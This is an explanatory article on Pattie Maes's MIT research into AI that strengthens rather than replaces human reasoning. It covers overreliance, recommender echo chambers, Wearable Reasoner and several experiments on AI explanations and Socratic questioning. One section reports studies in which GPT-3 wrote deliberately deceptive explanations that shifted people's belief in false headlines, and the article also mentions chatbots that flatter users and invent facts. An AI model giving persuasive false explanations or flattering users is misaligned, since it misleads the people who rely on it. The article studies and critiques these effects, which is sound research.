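# Pattie Maes's work on AI that strengthens human reasoning

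## Why does Maes want AI to strengthen human reasoning?

Pattie Maes is a Belgian-born computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people and computers work together. She earned her doctorate in Brussels in 1987, worked at MIT with the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, and then moved to the MIT Media Lab, where she leads the Fluid Interfaces group. In the 1990s she became known for software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, and for helping invent collaborative filtering, a technique behind many recommendation systems. Her group now builds and tests AI systems that support memory, learning and critical thinking. Maes argues that AI should make people better at thinking, and that today's chatbots too often do the thinking for them.

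Overreliance and critical thinking are recurring terms in this work. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or handing it a judgement one should make oneself. A walker who eats a mushroom because a chatbot confidently but wrongly said it was edible has relied on the chatbot too much. Critical thinking means weighing the reasons and evidence for a claim before accepting it. For example, someone who hears that a herbal tea cured a neighbour's cold might wonder whether the cold would have passed anyway.

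Logical validity is a narrower idea. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from the reasons given, whether or not those reasons are true. Suppose someone argues that every shop on a street closes on Sunday and the bakery is on that street, so the bakery closes on Sunday. If the bakery actually opens on Sundays, the first premise is false, but the argument is still valid because the conclusion follows from the premises. Socratic questioning, named after the Greek philosopher Socrates, is teaching by asking questions. For example, when a child wants to know what seven times eight is, a parent might ask what seven times seven is and how much more the child needs to add.

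### From smarter machines to smarter people

Many companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in every area. In Masters of Scale's *What humans get (and don't get) from AI*, an interview with Rana el Kaliouby that aired on 2 July 2025, Maes asked of AGI, "Why is this the goal?" She prefers intelligence augmentation, which means using AI to improve what people can do themselves instead of building machines that take over the task. Maes (1998), in *Intelligence Augmentation*, an interview with John Brockman dated 20 January 1998, had already described her work as "IA as opposed to AI". She repeated the point in spring 2026, when she told Mark Sullivan, in *Rather than simply making machines smarter*, that the same technologies should help people "become a better version of themselves".

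If the goal is to strengthen human reasoning, AI should be judged by how well the person and the machine do together. Maes's 2005 course slides, also titled *Intelligence Augmentation*, described this as a sum, human plus machine, and listed the human weaknesses that the machine should make up for. People have poor memories, attend to one thing at a time, and find probability and logic unintuitive. An AI that scores very well on a reasoning test could still add little if its users stopped reasoning when they used it.

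Maes thinks the usual design of a chatbot encourages people to stop reasoning for themselves. The user types a question and receives what she described in July 2025 as "a very authoritative answer, very long and complete". Nothing in the exchange requires the user to form a view first or check the answer afterwards. Her main example is students, who she said can hand in excellent homework while delegating the thinking and learning little. Teachers set essays so that students learn to write, but a student can hand in a good essay from a chatbot without learning to do so.

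According to the MIT Media Lab's undated summary of her Bloomberg Businessweek interview, Maes warns that an AI may improve the work someone produces today while weakening the ability they will need later, and that the better work makes the weakening hard to notice. The homework example illustrates this causal claim but doesn't prove it. Testing it requires taking the AI away and seeing how people manage, which is roughly what her group attempted in a study of brain activity during essay writing.

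Maes's remedy is for AI to sometimes ask a question before it gives an answer, or prompt users to reflect on what they already believe. The Media Lab's summary uses the term "productive friction" for a deliberate interruption, such as a question, that makes the user think before accepting an answer. Maes told el Kaliouby that an AI tutor could draw on everything in today's large models and still, like a good teacher, leave the student to work out the answer. In *Echo Chambers of One*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, she said that an AI could show users another perspective and need not always agree with them.

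### What happened to collaborative filtering

A chatbot that slows its users down may be hard to sell, and Maes has reason to take that problem seriously. In the mid-1990s her team built programs that recommended music and web pages. *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News, August 1995) described the method. A new user filled in a survey of tastes, and the program recommended what the users with the most similar answers liked. It needed no knowledge of music. Maes co-founded a company, Firefly, to sell the technique. Firefly ran a restaurant site called Boston Eats on the same principle, where Maes, who likes liver and kidneys, could get suggestions from other people who like them.

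A system of this kind can trap people in their existing tastes. Maes told el Kaliouby that her team had foreseen this problem and had always recommended that such a system also show users how unusual their taste was, along with things they had not yet taken an interest in.

Maes's 1998 interview supports the claim that she saw the danger early, although she described a different safeguard then. She warned that an agent choosing someone's news could produce "tunnel vision", and she compared two versions of a personalised newspaper that her group had built. One showed only the articles the agent predicted the reader would like. The other kept the whole newspaper and highlighted those articles, so readers could still come across stories they had not been looking for. Both versions made the same predictions, but the second left more of the choice to the reader, which is also the idea behind the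 Socratic chatbot.

Brockman asked her in that interview what would happen once companies with something to sell ran the agents. Maes talked mainly about privacy. She said users would own their profiles, and she pointed to a technical standard, proposed by Firefly and Netscape, that would let people decide which websites saw their data. Her answer covered who holds the information but not what a company would choose to recommend if its income depended on clicks. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already raised that worry in the mid-1990s, when he predicted in *Agents of Alienation* that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become the art of controlling the agents.

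Maes now describes what happened much as Lanier predicted. Social media companies earned their money from advertising, so they had a motive to show people whatever they were likely to click on. She said in July 2025 that the most extreme material excited people most, and that users drifted towards extremes. She called it "a very hard lesson learned" that the way a company makes money ends up deciding how it uses an invention, whatever the inventors hoped. Her account is valuable first-hand testimony, but it does not measure how much of the drift came from advertising and how much from users' own preferences.

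Maes expects chatbots to make matters worse. Social media sorted people into groups, but a chatbot that echoes its user can produce what she calls "bubbles of one". She doesn't think subscriptions solve the problem either. In the 2025 podcast, she pointed out that a chatbot that remembers past conversations is more helpful but also harder to leave, so a company with paying customers still gains from their dependence.

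### Measuring the effect on people

Maes wants to address the incentive problem by making AI's effects on people visible. Developers mostly compare models by their scores on physics problems, medical exams and similar tests. She also wants benchmarks for human impact, which would measure whether regular users think less for themselves or trust the AI when they should not. She told el Kaliouby that if the results were public, people could choose models that did less harm. Advancing Humans with AI, the research programme she leads with Pat Pataranutaporn, has worked on this since it launched at the Media Lab on 10 April 2025. She cites the group's month-long trial of chatbots and loneliness, which had about a thousand participants, as an example of such measurement.

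Benchmarks for reasoning are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the programme brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. The MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* lists the 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity they produced, along with scenarios that define good and bad behaviour by a model. One of the three areas they covered was reasoning, comprehension and agency. The workshop led to ImpactBench, a set of 18 benchmarks from outside experts that covers cognitive autonomy among other subjects. The testers run long conversations between a model and simulated users, and a second model judges the replies.

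This method can show that a chatbot gives complete answers when a student would need a hint, but it can't show that the student's reasoning got worse because no real students take part. In spring 2026, the scores displayed on ImpactBench were still synthetic and meant for demonstration. The human-impact tests Maes calls for therefore still require experiments with people, which take far longer than testing a model.

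### Chores and judgements

Maes's early career seems to point away from strengthening human reasoning, since the software agents of the 1990s were built to do work for people. In *Intelligent Software* (1995), she argued that untrained users would have to delegate to programs that knew their interests, and she looked forward to agents that would shop for their owners and remember things for them. Her group's email agent tracked how a user handled messages and then offered to do the same automatically.

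Critics told her at the time that this would make people stupid. Lanier argued that users lower their own standards to make an agent look clever. Maes responded to this criticism in 1997, in two public debates with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who wanted interfaces that leave the user in direct control. In Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, she conceded that "to some extent it's true," since someone who never repairs a car never learns how. She didn't mind this as long as a mechanic was always available, because she wanted to spend her time learning other things.

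A year later, she told Brockman that she was happy to let a machine check whether there was milk in the fridge, and did not mind getting worse at it, but that an agent should only assist with choosing what news to read. The distinction is sensible, probably because delegating a judgement can weaken a person's ability to supervise whoever now makes it. Someone who lets a machine check the milk can still tell whether there is any, but someone who delegates the choice of news gradually loses the knowledge they would need to notice a poor selection. Difficulty does not explain the distinction, since repairing an engine is much harder than picking an article.

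Many tasks fall between these cases. Drafting a complaint to a landlord is a chore for a lawyer but good practice for a student. A chatbot would have to know the user's purpose to tell whether a question would help or annoy them. Maes raised a similar problem in 1995, when she asked whether agents should teach their owners better habits, "and if so, who defines 'better'?" She has not given a general answer. Letting users choose respects their independence, but she also observed in 1997 that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes.

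### If the AI is usually right

In 1998 Maes gave two reasons to be careful about delegating to an agent. The agent may not do the task well enough, or the person may not want to lose the ability to do it. Both reasons appear in her recent interviews, often together. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can AI Help Build Smarter Humans?*, an undated summary of a podcast interview, reports her concern that people trust systems that still invent facts and flatter their users, and then her worry that people outsource their thinking. The first reason depends on how good the AI is, and AI has been improving quickly.

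If an AI answers 90 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, a person who always accepts its answers also scores 90. A person who checks the answers gains a point for each wrong answer they correct and loses a point for each right answer they reject, so checking raises their score only if they make more corrections than mistaken rejections. They can make at most ten corrections, or two if the AI gets 98 right.

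This count treats all mistakes alike, although some do far more harm than others. In the 1997 debate, Maes said she built agents for tasks where an error, such as suggesting a web page the user does not want, does little harm. Errors are still a good reason to check an AI's answers when a mistake would do serious harm or the AI has a poor record, but they do little to justify a permanent rule that people should work things out themselves.

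The argument from skill applies even when AI makes no errors. Maes's example in 1998 was the pocket calculator, which gives the right answer but has left people worse at mental arithmetic. A more accurate AI would, if anything, strengthen this argument, because people would have less reason to practise. Maes is also concerned with agency. When the MIT Media Lab announced the Advancing Humans with AI programme, she said that people should "maintain agency and purpose". In the 2025 podcast she added that AI suggestions can shift people's beliefs without their noticing. Such a shift takes away some of a person's agency even if the new beliefs are correct.

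A serious objection to Maes's view is that if an AI answers some kind of question more accurately than its user does, a user who insists on thinking it through will be wrong more often, and in medicine or finance the mistakes can be harmful. Practice also takes time that the person could spend on something else. Maes makes this second point well herself in her remarks about car repair, and the calculator example supports her opponents' view as much as hers, since few people want to go back to long division. To answer these objections, she has to show that reasoning is unlike arithmetic. The most promising reply is that people need reasoning to decide when to defer, and to whom. Her car repair example assumed that help would always be available and that the mechanic was working for the customer. Her experience with recommendation systems gives her grounds to doubt the second assumption.

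That reply supports deferring to an AI only on factual questions where the AI has a good record and the user doesn't need to learn the subject. Maes's case is much stronger in education, and in political or personal decisions where the user has to live with the judgement and defend it. Even there, it assumes that an AI can strengthen someone's reasoning in practice. Shneiderman ended the 1997 debate by pleading with designers to run proper studies of "real users doing real tasks". Maes's group has since run several studies on reasoning, starting in 2020 with a study of Wearable Reasoner, a device that tells its wearer whether a spoken claim comes with evidence.

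## Do AI explanations help people judge arguments?

Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn, Yaoli Mao and Maes built Wearable Reasoner around a pair of audio glasses. *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, 2020) presents the device as a proof of concept for a wearable AI that helps people reason despite their own biases and the misinformation they hear.

The device uses argument mining, the automatic detection of claims, supporting reasons and the links between them in text or speech. Bild described the steps in *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, an article on the technology site Hackster. A microphone in the glasses picks up speech, and a phone turns it into text. One online service adds punctuation, and another runs a classifier, a program that checks whether a claim comes with evidence. The wearer then hears the result through speakers in the glasses.

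The glasses have two modes. Suppose someone says that the city should ban cars from the centre because the local hospital treats fewer asthma attacks on car-free days. In the basic mode, the wearer hears only that the claim has evidence. In the explained mode, the wearer also hears a sample of the evidence, here the part about the hospital.

The team trained the classifier on IBM Debater data, a collection of labelled claims and evidence on 58 divisive topics. Bild gives its average accuracy as 90.5%, which means nine or ten mistakes in every 100 statements. The share of its "has evidence" verdicts that are wrong depends on how often people give evidence. If 50 of the 100 statements come with evidence, and the classifier errs equally often on both kinds, about one in ten of those verdicts is wrong. If only 10 come with evidence, it correctly labels nine of them but also mislabels about nine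 of the other 90, so nearly half of those verdicts are wrong. Errors in transcribing the speech would add to these mistakes.

The explained mode gives some protection against these mistakes, since a wearer who hears a sample that is obviously not evidence can ignore the verdict. But this mode doesn't help when the classifier misses evidence, because the device only plays a sample when it has found evidence.

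### More agreement or better reasoning?

The team tested both modes by giving people arguments on divisive social issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with each claim, how reasonable it was, and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation backing it. When the feedback included an explanation, they agreed more with claims that came with evidence than with those that didn't, and found them more reasonable. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner*, calls these effects significant but doesn't give their size, and it mentions no effect on willingness to donate. In interviews, participants said they were happy to have a second opinion.

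The classifier detects whether a claim comes with evidence, but does not check whether that evidence is true or any good. Someone who says the town should close its library because one neighbour never borrows books has offered evidence, but it is weak. Giving more weight to claims with evidence is usually a good habit, but a wearer who hears that this claim has evidence might find it more reasonable than it is.

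The rise in agreement could therefore come from better reasoning or from persuasion by the device. An experiment could separate the two by including arguments with bad evidence. People who reasoned better would agree more only when the evidence was good, while people who followed the device would agree more whenever its feedback was positive.

The project page also makes the stronger claim that explanation "prevents an over-reliance on the technology" because users can think about the AI's reasons and learn from them. Testing this requires an AI that is sometimes wrong, since overreliance includes accepting its mistakes. In a later thesis that Maes advised, *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, Danry (2023) examined how easily deceptive AI explanations sway people and warned about overreliance on such tools.

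### When the explanation is false

The group's largest test of false explanations had 1,192 participants, all in the United States, who gave 23,840 ratings. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the 589 who judged headlines. Maes is missing from the published author list, but a note on the first page lists her as an equal contributor and attributes the omission to a technical error.

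The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to write two explanations for each of 28 headlines. One argued that the headline was true and the other that it was false, so one of each pair was deceptive. For example, a false headline announced that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour.

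Participants rated each of 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see the verdict alone and others to see it with an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The published statistical model implies these average ratings after people had seen the AI's feedback:

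| Headline and AI verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, AI right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, AI right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself, which lowered belief in true headlines by about a point even without an explanation. A false explanation lowered it by another quarter of a point and raised belief in false headlines by a quarter of a point. People still rated true headlines slightly above false ones after wrong verdicts alone, but adding false explanations reversed that order.

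Correct explanations helped people tell true headlines from false ones, widening the gap between them by 0.22 points, but false explanations shrank it by 0.50. On these figures, adding explanations improves people's judgement on average only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold could be higher for an AI that people trust more, since this one was wrong half the time and participants may have grown wary of it.

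Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones. For true headlines, an honest explanation moved the average rating by 0.54 points and a deceptive one by 0.94. Part of this difference may be because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can lower their rating much more than they can raise it. Some of the honest explanations were also poor. One wrongly described Jens Stoltenberg, then the head of NATO, as its deputy secretary-general.

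For trivia, by contrast, wrong verdicts changed people's ratings a great deal, but adding false explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggested that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. These results deserve some caution, because the preprint lists as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation was correct about the colour.

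### Who resists a false explanation?

One might expect people who reflect before answering to resist better. The researchers measured reflection with three questions from the cognitive reflection test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

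Higher scores on the three-question test of reflection did not reliably protect people from the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Designers therefore can't assume that thoughtful users will catch the AI's mistakes. Reflection may still help, since three questions measure it only roughly.

People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggested overconfidence as a cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation may have made them feel well informed.

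The researchers checked whether each verdict followed from the reasons the AI gave. The bus tour explanation was logically invalid, because an organisation can run a tour without holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". When a deceptive explanation was invalid, people's belief in false headlines was about a quarter of a point lower than when it was valid. Validity made almost no difference for true headlines.

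The MIT Media Lab's summary, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), treats this as a reason to teach people logic. The evidence for that is fairly weak because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. One invalid explanation supported a story that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce after a shocking revelation, which many people would doubt whatever reasons the AI gave.

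People also can't detect a false premise by checking an argument's logic. In response to a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the AI wrote that Biden had never visited troops there. The argument is valid because the headline would be false if that premise were true, so only someone who knows or looks up the facts can reject it. Wearable Reasoner would have the same problem, because it would count a claim as having evidence even if the evidence were invented.

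### When people can check the evidence

A more recent experiment found that explanations did not make people accept more of an AI's mistakes. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to work with an AI fact-checker. Each person saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. The AI was wrong on half of them. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

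Some participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and the percentage. People used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with no explanation. The differences were not statistically significant.

The results most likely differ from those of Danry's study because these participants could check what the AI told them. The explanations referred directly to two documents that the AI had used, and participants could open them with one click. For a claim that a windmill can never repay the energy spent on building it, the explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less. Participants could check whether that passage was in the document. Danry's participants had no such documents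 beside the headline.

About 64% of people in the 2026 study opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't prove that they made the difference. The two studies also differed in other ways. Danry's team ranked GPT-3's explanations and kept the best ones, to see what deceptive explanations could do "at their best". Warren's participants saw how certain the AI was, and could choose more research without deciding whether the claim was true. That choice is a cruder measure than a five-point rating. Warren's team recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but the extra effect of false explanations in Danry's study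 was small, so Warren's study could have missed a similar effect.

Explanations may discourage people from checking sources. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Reading a summary instead of the source saved effort and did no measurable harm in this study. It would be riskier if the AI quoted its sources selectively, which Warren and colleagues warn could be very persuasive. Even with access to the evidence, people accepted about a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

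### From audio glasses to a smartwatch

A device that people wear during conversations gives them much less time to check. In *Factually*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2025) noted that Wearable Reasoner's spoken feedback is also awkward in company, and proposed a watch or ring that vibrates instead. Danry and Maes joined some of that team to test the idea in *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026). They gave 34 university staff and students a smartwatch that flagged false claims in videos by vibrating and showing a short explanation. Unlike Wearable Reasoner, it was meant to judge whether a claim was true. The researchers scripted the alerts with deliberate mistakes, so that the watch was right 87.5% of the time.

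When the watch was right, average belief in false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 on a seven-point scale, whereas people without the watch ended at 3.92. Participants also made about twice as many checks, but the researchers counted each glance at the watch as a check, and a glance shows only that someone read the AI's verdict, not that they tested it.

Belief in a true claim fell by about a point when the watch wrongly flagged it and rose by about a point and a half when the watch left it alone. The watch did much less harm when it failed to flag a false claim. People therefore relied too much on its alerts even though each came with a reason, which counts against the claim that explanation prevents overreliance. The experiment had no version in which the watch only vibrated, so it can't show whether the explanations reduced or increased overreliance.

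The team has since built a working version. According to MIT Media Lab's *Feeling-the-Facts* (2026), it gave the correct verdict on 77% of 125 real claims, making it less accurate than the simulated watch. The system vibrates only when a claim matters to the wearer and credible evidence contradicts it, and it sends the sources to the wearer's phone. Wearers can check for themselves, as Warren's participants could, but they would have to stop and read in the middle of a conversation. The lab plans to test the system in everyday use.

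## Do questions work better than explanations?

An AI that explains its verdict still tells the user what to conclude. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), from the team behind Wearable Reasoner, introduced AI-framed questioning, which withholds the verdict and turns the content of the AI's explanation into a question for the user to answer. The team tested it on 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. An earlier MIT Media Lab project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants.

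GPT-3 generated the statements. One was that violent video games cause aggression, and its evidence was that a player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, an online shooting game. This is a hasty generalisation. Even if the stabbing happened as described, one case can't show that such games make people violent in general.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. The no-feedback group judged the Counter-Strike argument unaided. The causal explanation group saw the AI's assessment and the reason for it, which here would be that the argument draws a general rule from a single incident. The questioning group instead got a question, which Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* summarizes: if one person who played a violent game was aggressive, will everyone who plays one be aggressive?

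### Advice that was always correct

People who got questions recognised flawed statements more often than people who got explanations or no feedback. The difference was statistically significant, which means chance alone would rarely produce it, but it could still be small.

Danry and colleagues claim this gain only for flawed statements. That restriction matters because a question can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Suppose someone judges ten flawed arguments and ten valid ones. Unaided, they catch six flawed arguments and accept eight valid ones, so they get 14 right. If questions lead them to catch eight flawed arguments but accept only six valid ones, they still get 14 right. To improve their logical discernment, meaning their accuracy in telling valid statements from invalid ones, people need to catch more flaws without rejecting more good arguments.

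The AI's feedback was also always correct, so the experiment can't show that questions reduce overreliance. Anyone in the explanation group could have scored perfectly by accepting every assessment, so their lower accuracy means they rejected or ignored some good advice. The questions helped people reach right answers that some in the explanation group didn't accept when the AI gave them directly.

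An AI that wrongly thought an argument was flawed would ask a misleading question. This might do less harm than a wrong verdict, because the user could answer that the argument is fine. But a question can also carry a strong hint. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, reproduces another example from the study, in which the AI responded to a claim that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill "ended up being repealed". The AI asked whether the failure of one British bill meant that other government actions must fail too, and few readers would think the expected answer was yes.

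Another problem with the example is that Britain never repealed the law. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. The AI's question accepted the false premise and directed attention to whether the conclusion followed from it. This was a fair way to test logic, but a user could answer perfectly and still believe that Britain had repealed the law.

Participants liked being asked questions. Danry told the journalist Melissa Heikkilä that people felt they had reached the answers themselves and were in charge (*A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, MIT Technology Review). That feeling is welcome given Maes's concern with agency, but the AI had chosen which weakness people should look at. An AI that questioned only the arguments on one side of a debate could steer its users while leaving them sure that they had made up their own minds.

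According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, questions also made people want more information before deciding. The study did not test whether people who said they wanted more information would look for it. The result is still promising, because in Warren's fact-checking experiment people who got explanations opened fewer of the source documents.

### Why would a question help?

The team's answer is self-explanation. Students tend to understand material better when they explain it to themselves than when they only receive an explanation. In *Critical Inker*, a 2026 paper on a writing tool, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes attribute the effect to putting one's reasoning into words, which exposes gaps and prompts people to fill them. Someone asked whether all players of violent games become aggressive will probably think of some who are gentle, and so find the counterexample themselves and understand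 why it matters.

Another possible reason is that questions might provoke less resistance. The statements were about divisive issues, and people who agree with a conclusion may resent being told that the argument for it is bad. An experiment could separate the two explanations by including arguments on subjects people don't feel strongly about. If questions help there as well, self-explanation is the more likely cause.

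Research on mathematics teaching partly supports self-explanation. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. Some only solved problems, some chose explanations of their steps from a menu, and some wrote explanations in their own words and got feedback from a large language model. All three groups improved, and their final test scores did not differ significantly. However, the people who had written their own explanations gave better explanations on transfer problems, which call for a familiar method in a new setting.

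The experiment had about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in test scores. Explaining also takes time that students could spend solving more problems, so equal scores may mean the two activities were about equally useful. The better explanations are worth having for Maes's purposes even without higher scores.

### Questions about one's own writing

In the 2023 study, people judged short statements that someone else had supplied. Critical Inker applies the same idea to a writer's own essay. The writer finishes a draft in a plain text editor with no feedback, because Hugenroth and colleagues think interruptions disrupt writing. The writer then presses a button to start the analysis.

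A language model first extracts the argument. It quotes the main claim, finds each reason and records what the reason supports. It also separates reasons that stand alone from reasons that work only together. For example, "the cake contains nuts" and "Sam is allergic to nuts" support the claim that Sam shouldn't eat the cake only when combined. This is argument mining, as in Wearable Reasoner, but this system also checks whether the reasons support the claim. It takes each link separately, assumes that the evidence is true, and works through the logic before labelling the link valid or invalid. The team got worse results when they asked the model to extract and check the argument at once.

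The system then lists the flaws, starting with the most serious, and a chatbot raises them one at a time. Suppose a student argues that school should start at ten because the swimming team won a race after moving its practice to the afternoon. The chatbot might ask how the team's win supports a later start for everyone. If the student misses the point, the next question is more direct. Once the student says the team might have won for other reasons, the system adds a comment beside the sentence as a reminder to revise it. A progress bar shows how many flaws remain.

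Critical Inker also has a visual mode, which marks the flaws in red and explains them. Both modes use the same analysis, so a large enough trial comparing them would be a good test of whether questions work better than explanations.

According to *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, 2026), a poster for an April 2026 workshop, the tool would give no suggestions. But the instructions published with the paper tell the chatbot to offer to suggest an improvement once the writer has recognised a mistake. A writer who always accepts finds the flaws but leaves the AI to fix them, and fixing an argument is also part of learning to reason.

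### How often would the tool question a good argument?

Hugenroth and colleagues checked the analysis against examples labelled by people. On 100 essays, the links it found between claims and reasons overlapped 91.2% with the human labels. On 100 pairs of sentences, it was right 87% of the time about whether one followed from the other. The team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was slightly faster than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at extracting arguments. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on the sentence pairs, but a six-point gap could be chance in a sample of 100. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

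With an accuracy of 87% per link, the system is likely to make at least one mistake in an essay with many links. If an essay has ten links and the errors are independent, the chance that the system judges all ten correctly is 0.87^10, or about 25%. In about three out of four such essays, it would misjudge at least one link, and the writer would either get a needless question or hear nothing about a real flaw.

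The figure may not carry over to essays. The sentence pairs came from a dataset of short descriptions of photographs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as "a man is playing an instrument" from "a man is playing a guitar". Arguments in essays are rarely that simple. The model is instructed to judge validity "strictly", but many good arguments are not strictly valid. If nearly every shop on a street closes on Sundays, it is reasonable to expect the bakery there to be closed, though it might be an exception. A strict checker could lead a writer to rework an argument that only needed the word "probably".

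Seven people tried the tool in a pilot, three with the visual mode and four with the chatbot. One chatbot user said that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Another complained that the chatbot had asked something the essay answered a few sentences later, but added that arguing with it had encouraged them to develop the point. A mistaken question may therefore still be useful if the writer is willing to argue back. But the pilot was small and didn't measure whether the participants' essays or reasoning improved, so it can't show a benefit. In *Repurposing Text-Generating AI into a Thought-Provoking Writing Tutor* (2023), 15 university students also found the repeated questioning of Scraft, an earlier Socratic writing tool, helpful, but said that its feedback was sometimes factually wrong.

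A general chatbot is often a poor Socratic teacher, which is a reason for Critical Inker's elaborate design. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate lessons in which a teacher discusses a flawed argument with a student who believes it. In 60% of the lessons, the teacher repeated the student's words and added nothing. In 53% it never openly challenged the student, and in 90% it relied on one strategy, recommending a broader context and a balanced view.

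Shi's team then built a tutor, LFTutor, that breaks each reply into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption connecting them, and asks for whichever part is missing. Unlike Critical Inker's chatbot, it also says directly what is wrong with a complete argument. Twenty people who used LFTutor rated it above ordinary chatbots. Their ratings are evidence of a better teaching style, but they don't measure whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies.

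### Questions for doctors and office workers

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Heikkilä that he would like to see the 2023 method tried in the real world, for example to help doctors with diagnoses. Tan did not work on that study but later co-wrote a workshop paper with Danry and Maes, *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning*.

A Dutch team has since shown doctors something similar to help them choose treatments. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) copied a system that predicts how well three treatments for chronic back pain will work, and added questions beside the predictions. The questions included whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a threshold at 50, and when and where on the spine the patient had previously had surgery.

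Six spine specialists thought the questions would not help them much. They already considered earlier operations routinely, and they didn't think the patient's age was so important. They thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for less experienced colleagues. These opinions came from interviews, and the study did not measure whether the questions changed any decisions. Still, the opinions suggest a limit to the 2023 result. A question helps when it raises something the person would have missed, so an AI that questions experts needs to know a good deal about how they already think.

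Better evidence about overreliance comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means designing interfaces that make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. If the plan was to summarise the longest reviews, for instance, they might notice that it assumed long reviews were typical. A second group had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

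Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage over doing one and may have been worse. These results support Maes's general approach on overreliance, which the 2023 study could not test. They also suggest that the choice of question matters more than the number of questions. Identifying assumptions is close to what people do with AI-framed questioning and Critical Inker, since both direct attention to the step between a reason and a conclusion.

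Participants, however, thought that the exercise about altering a step was more helpful. People's opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether it works. Degen (2026) found a similar mismatch among students formulating research questions. Students who worked with a Socratic AI reported significantly more reflection and independent thinking than the comparison group, but independent raters found no detectable difference in the quality of the two groups' questions. The benefit may take longer to appear, but it is equally possible that a conversation full of questions feels like deep thought whether or not it improves anything. The same doubt applies to the enthusiastic remarks from Critical Inker's pilot.

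### Will people put up with it?

Lior Zalmanson, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, told Heikkilä that the 2023 study showed the importance of adding friction to chatbots. Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard who also spoke to Heikkilä, welcomed the method but doubted that people in a hurry would often choose to think critically when they could have a ready answer. Later research gives some support to both views.

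Ghosh and colleagues describe an influential experiment in which Zana Buçinca found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so these designs may be hard to sell. Ghosh's result is more encouraging, since the most effective exercise added no measurable mental load, but participants in an experiment, unlike customers, have agreed to do the exercise.

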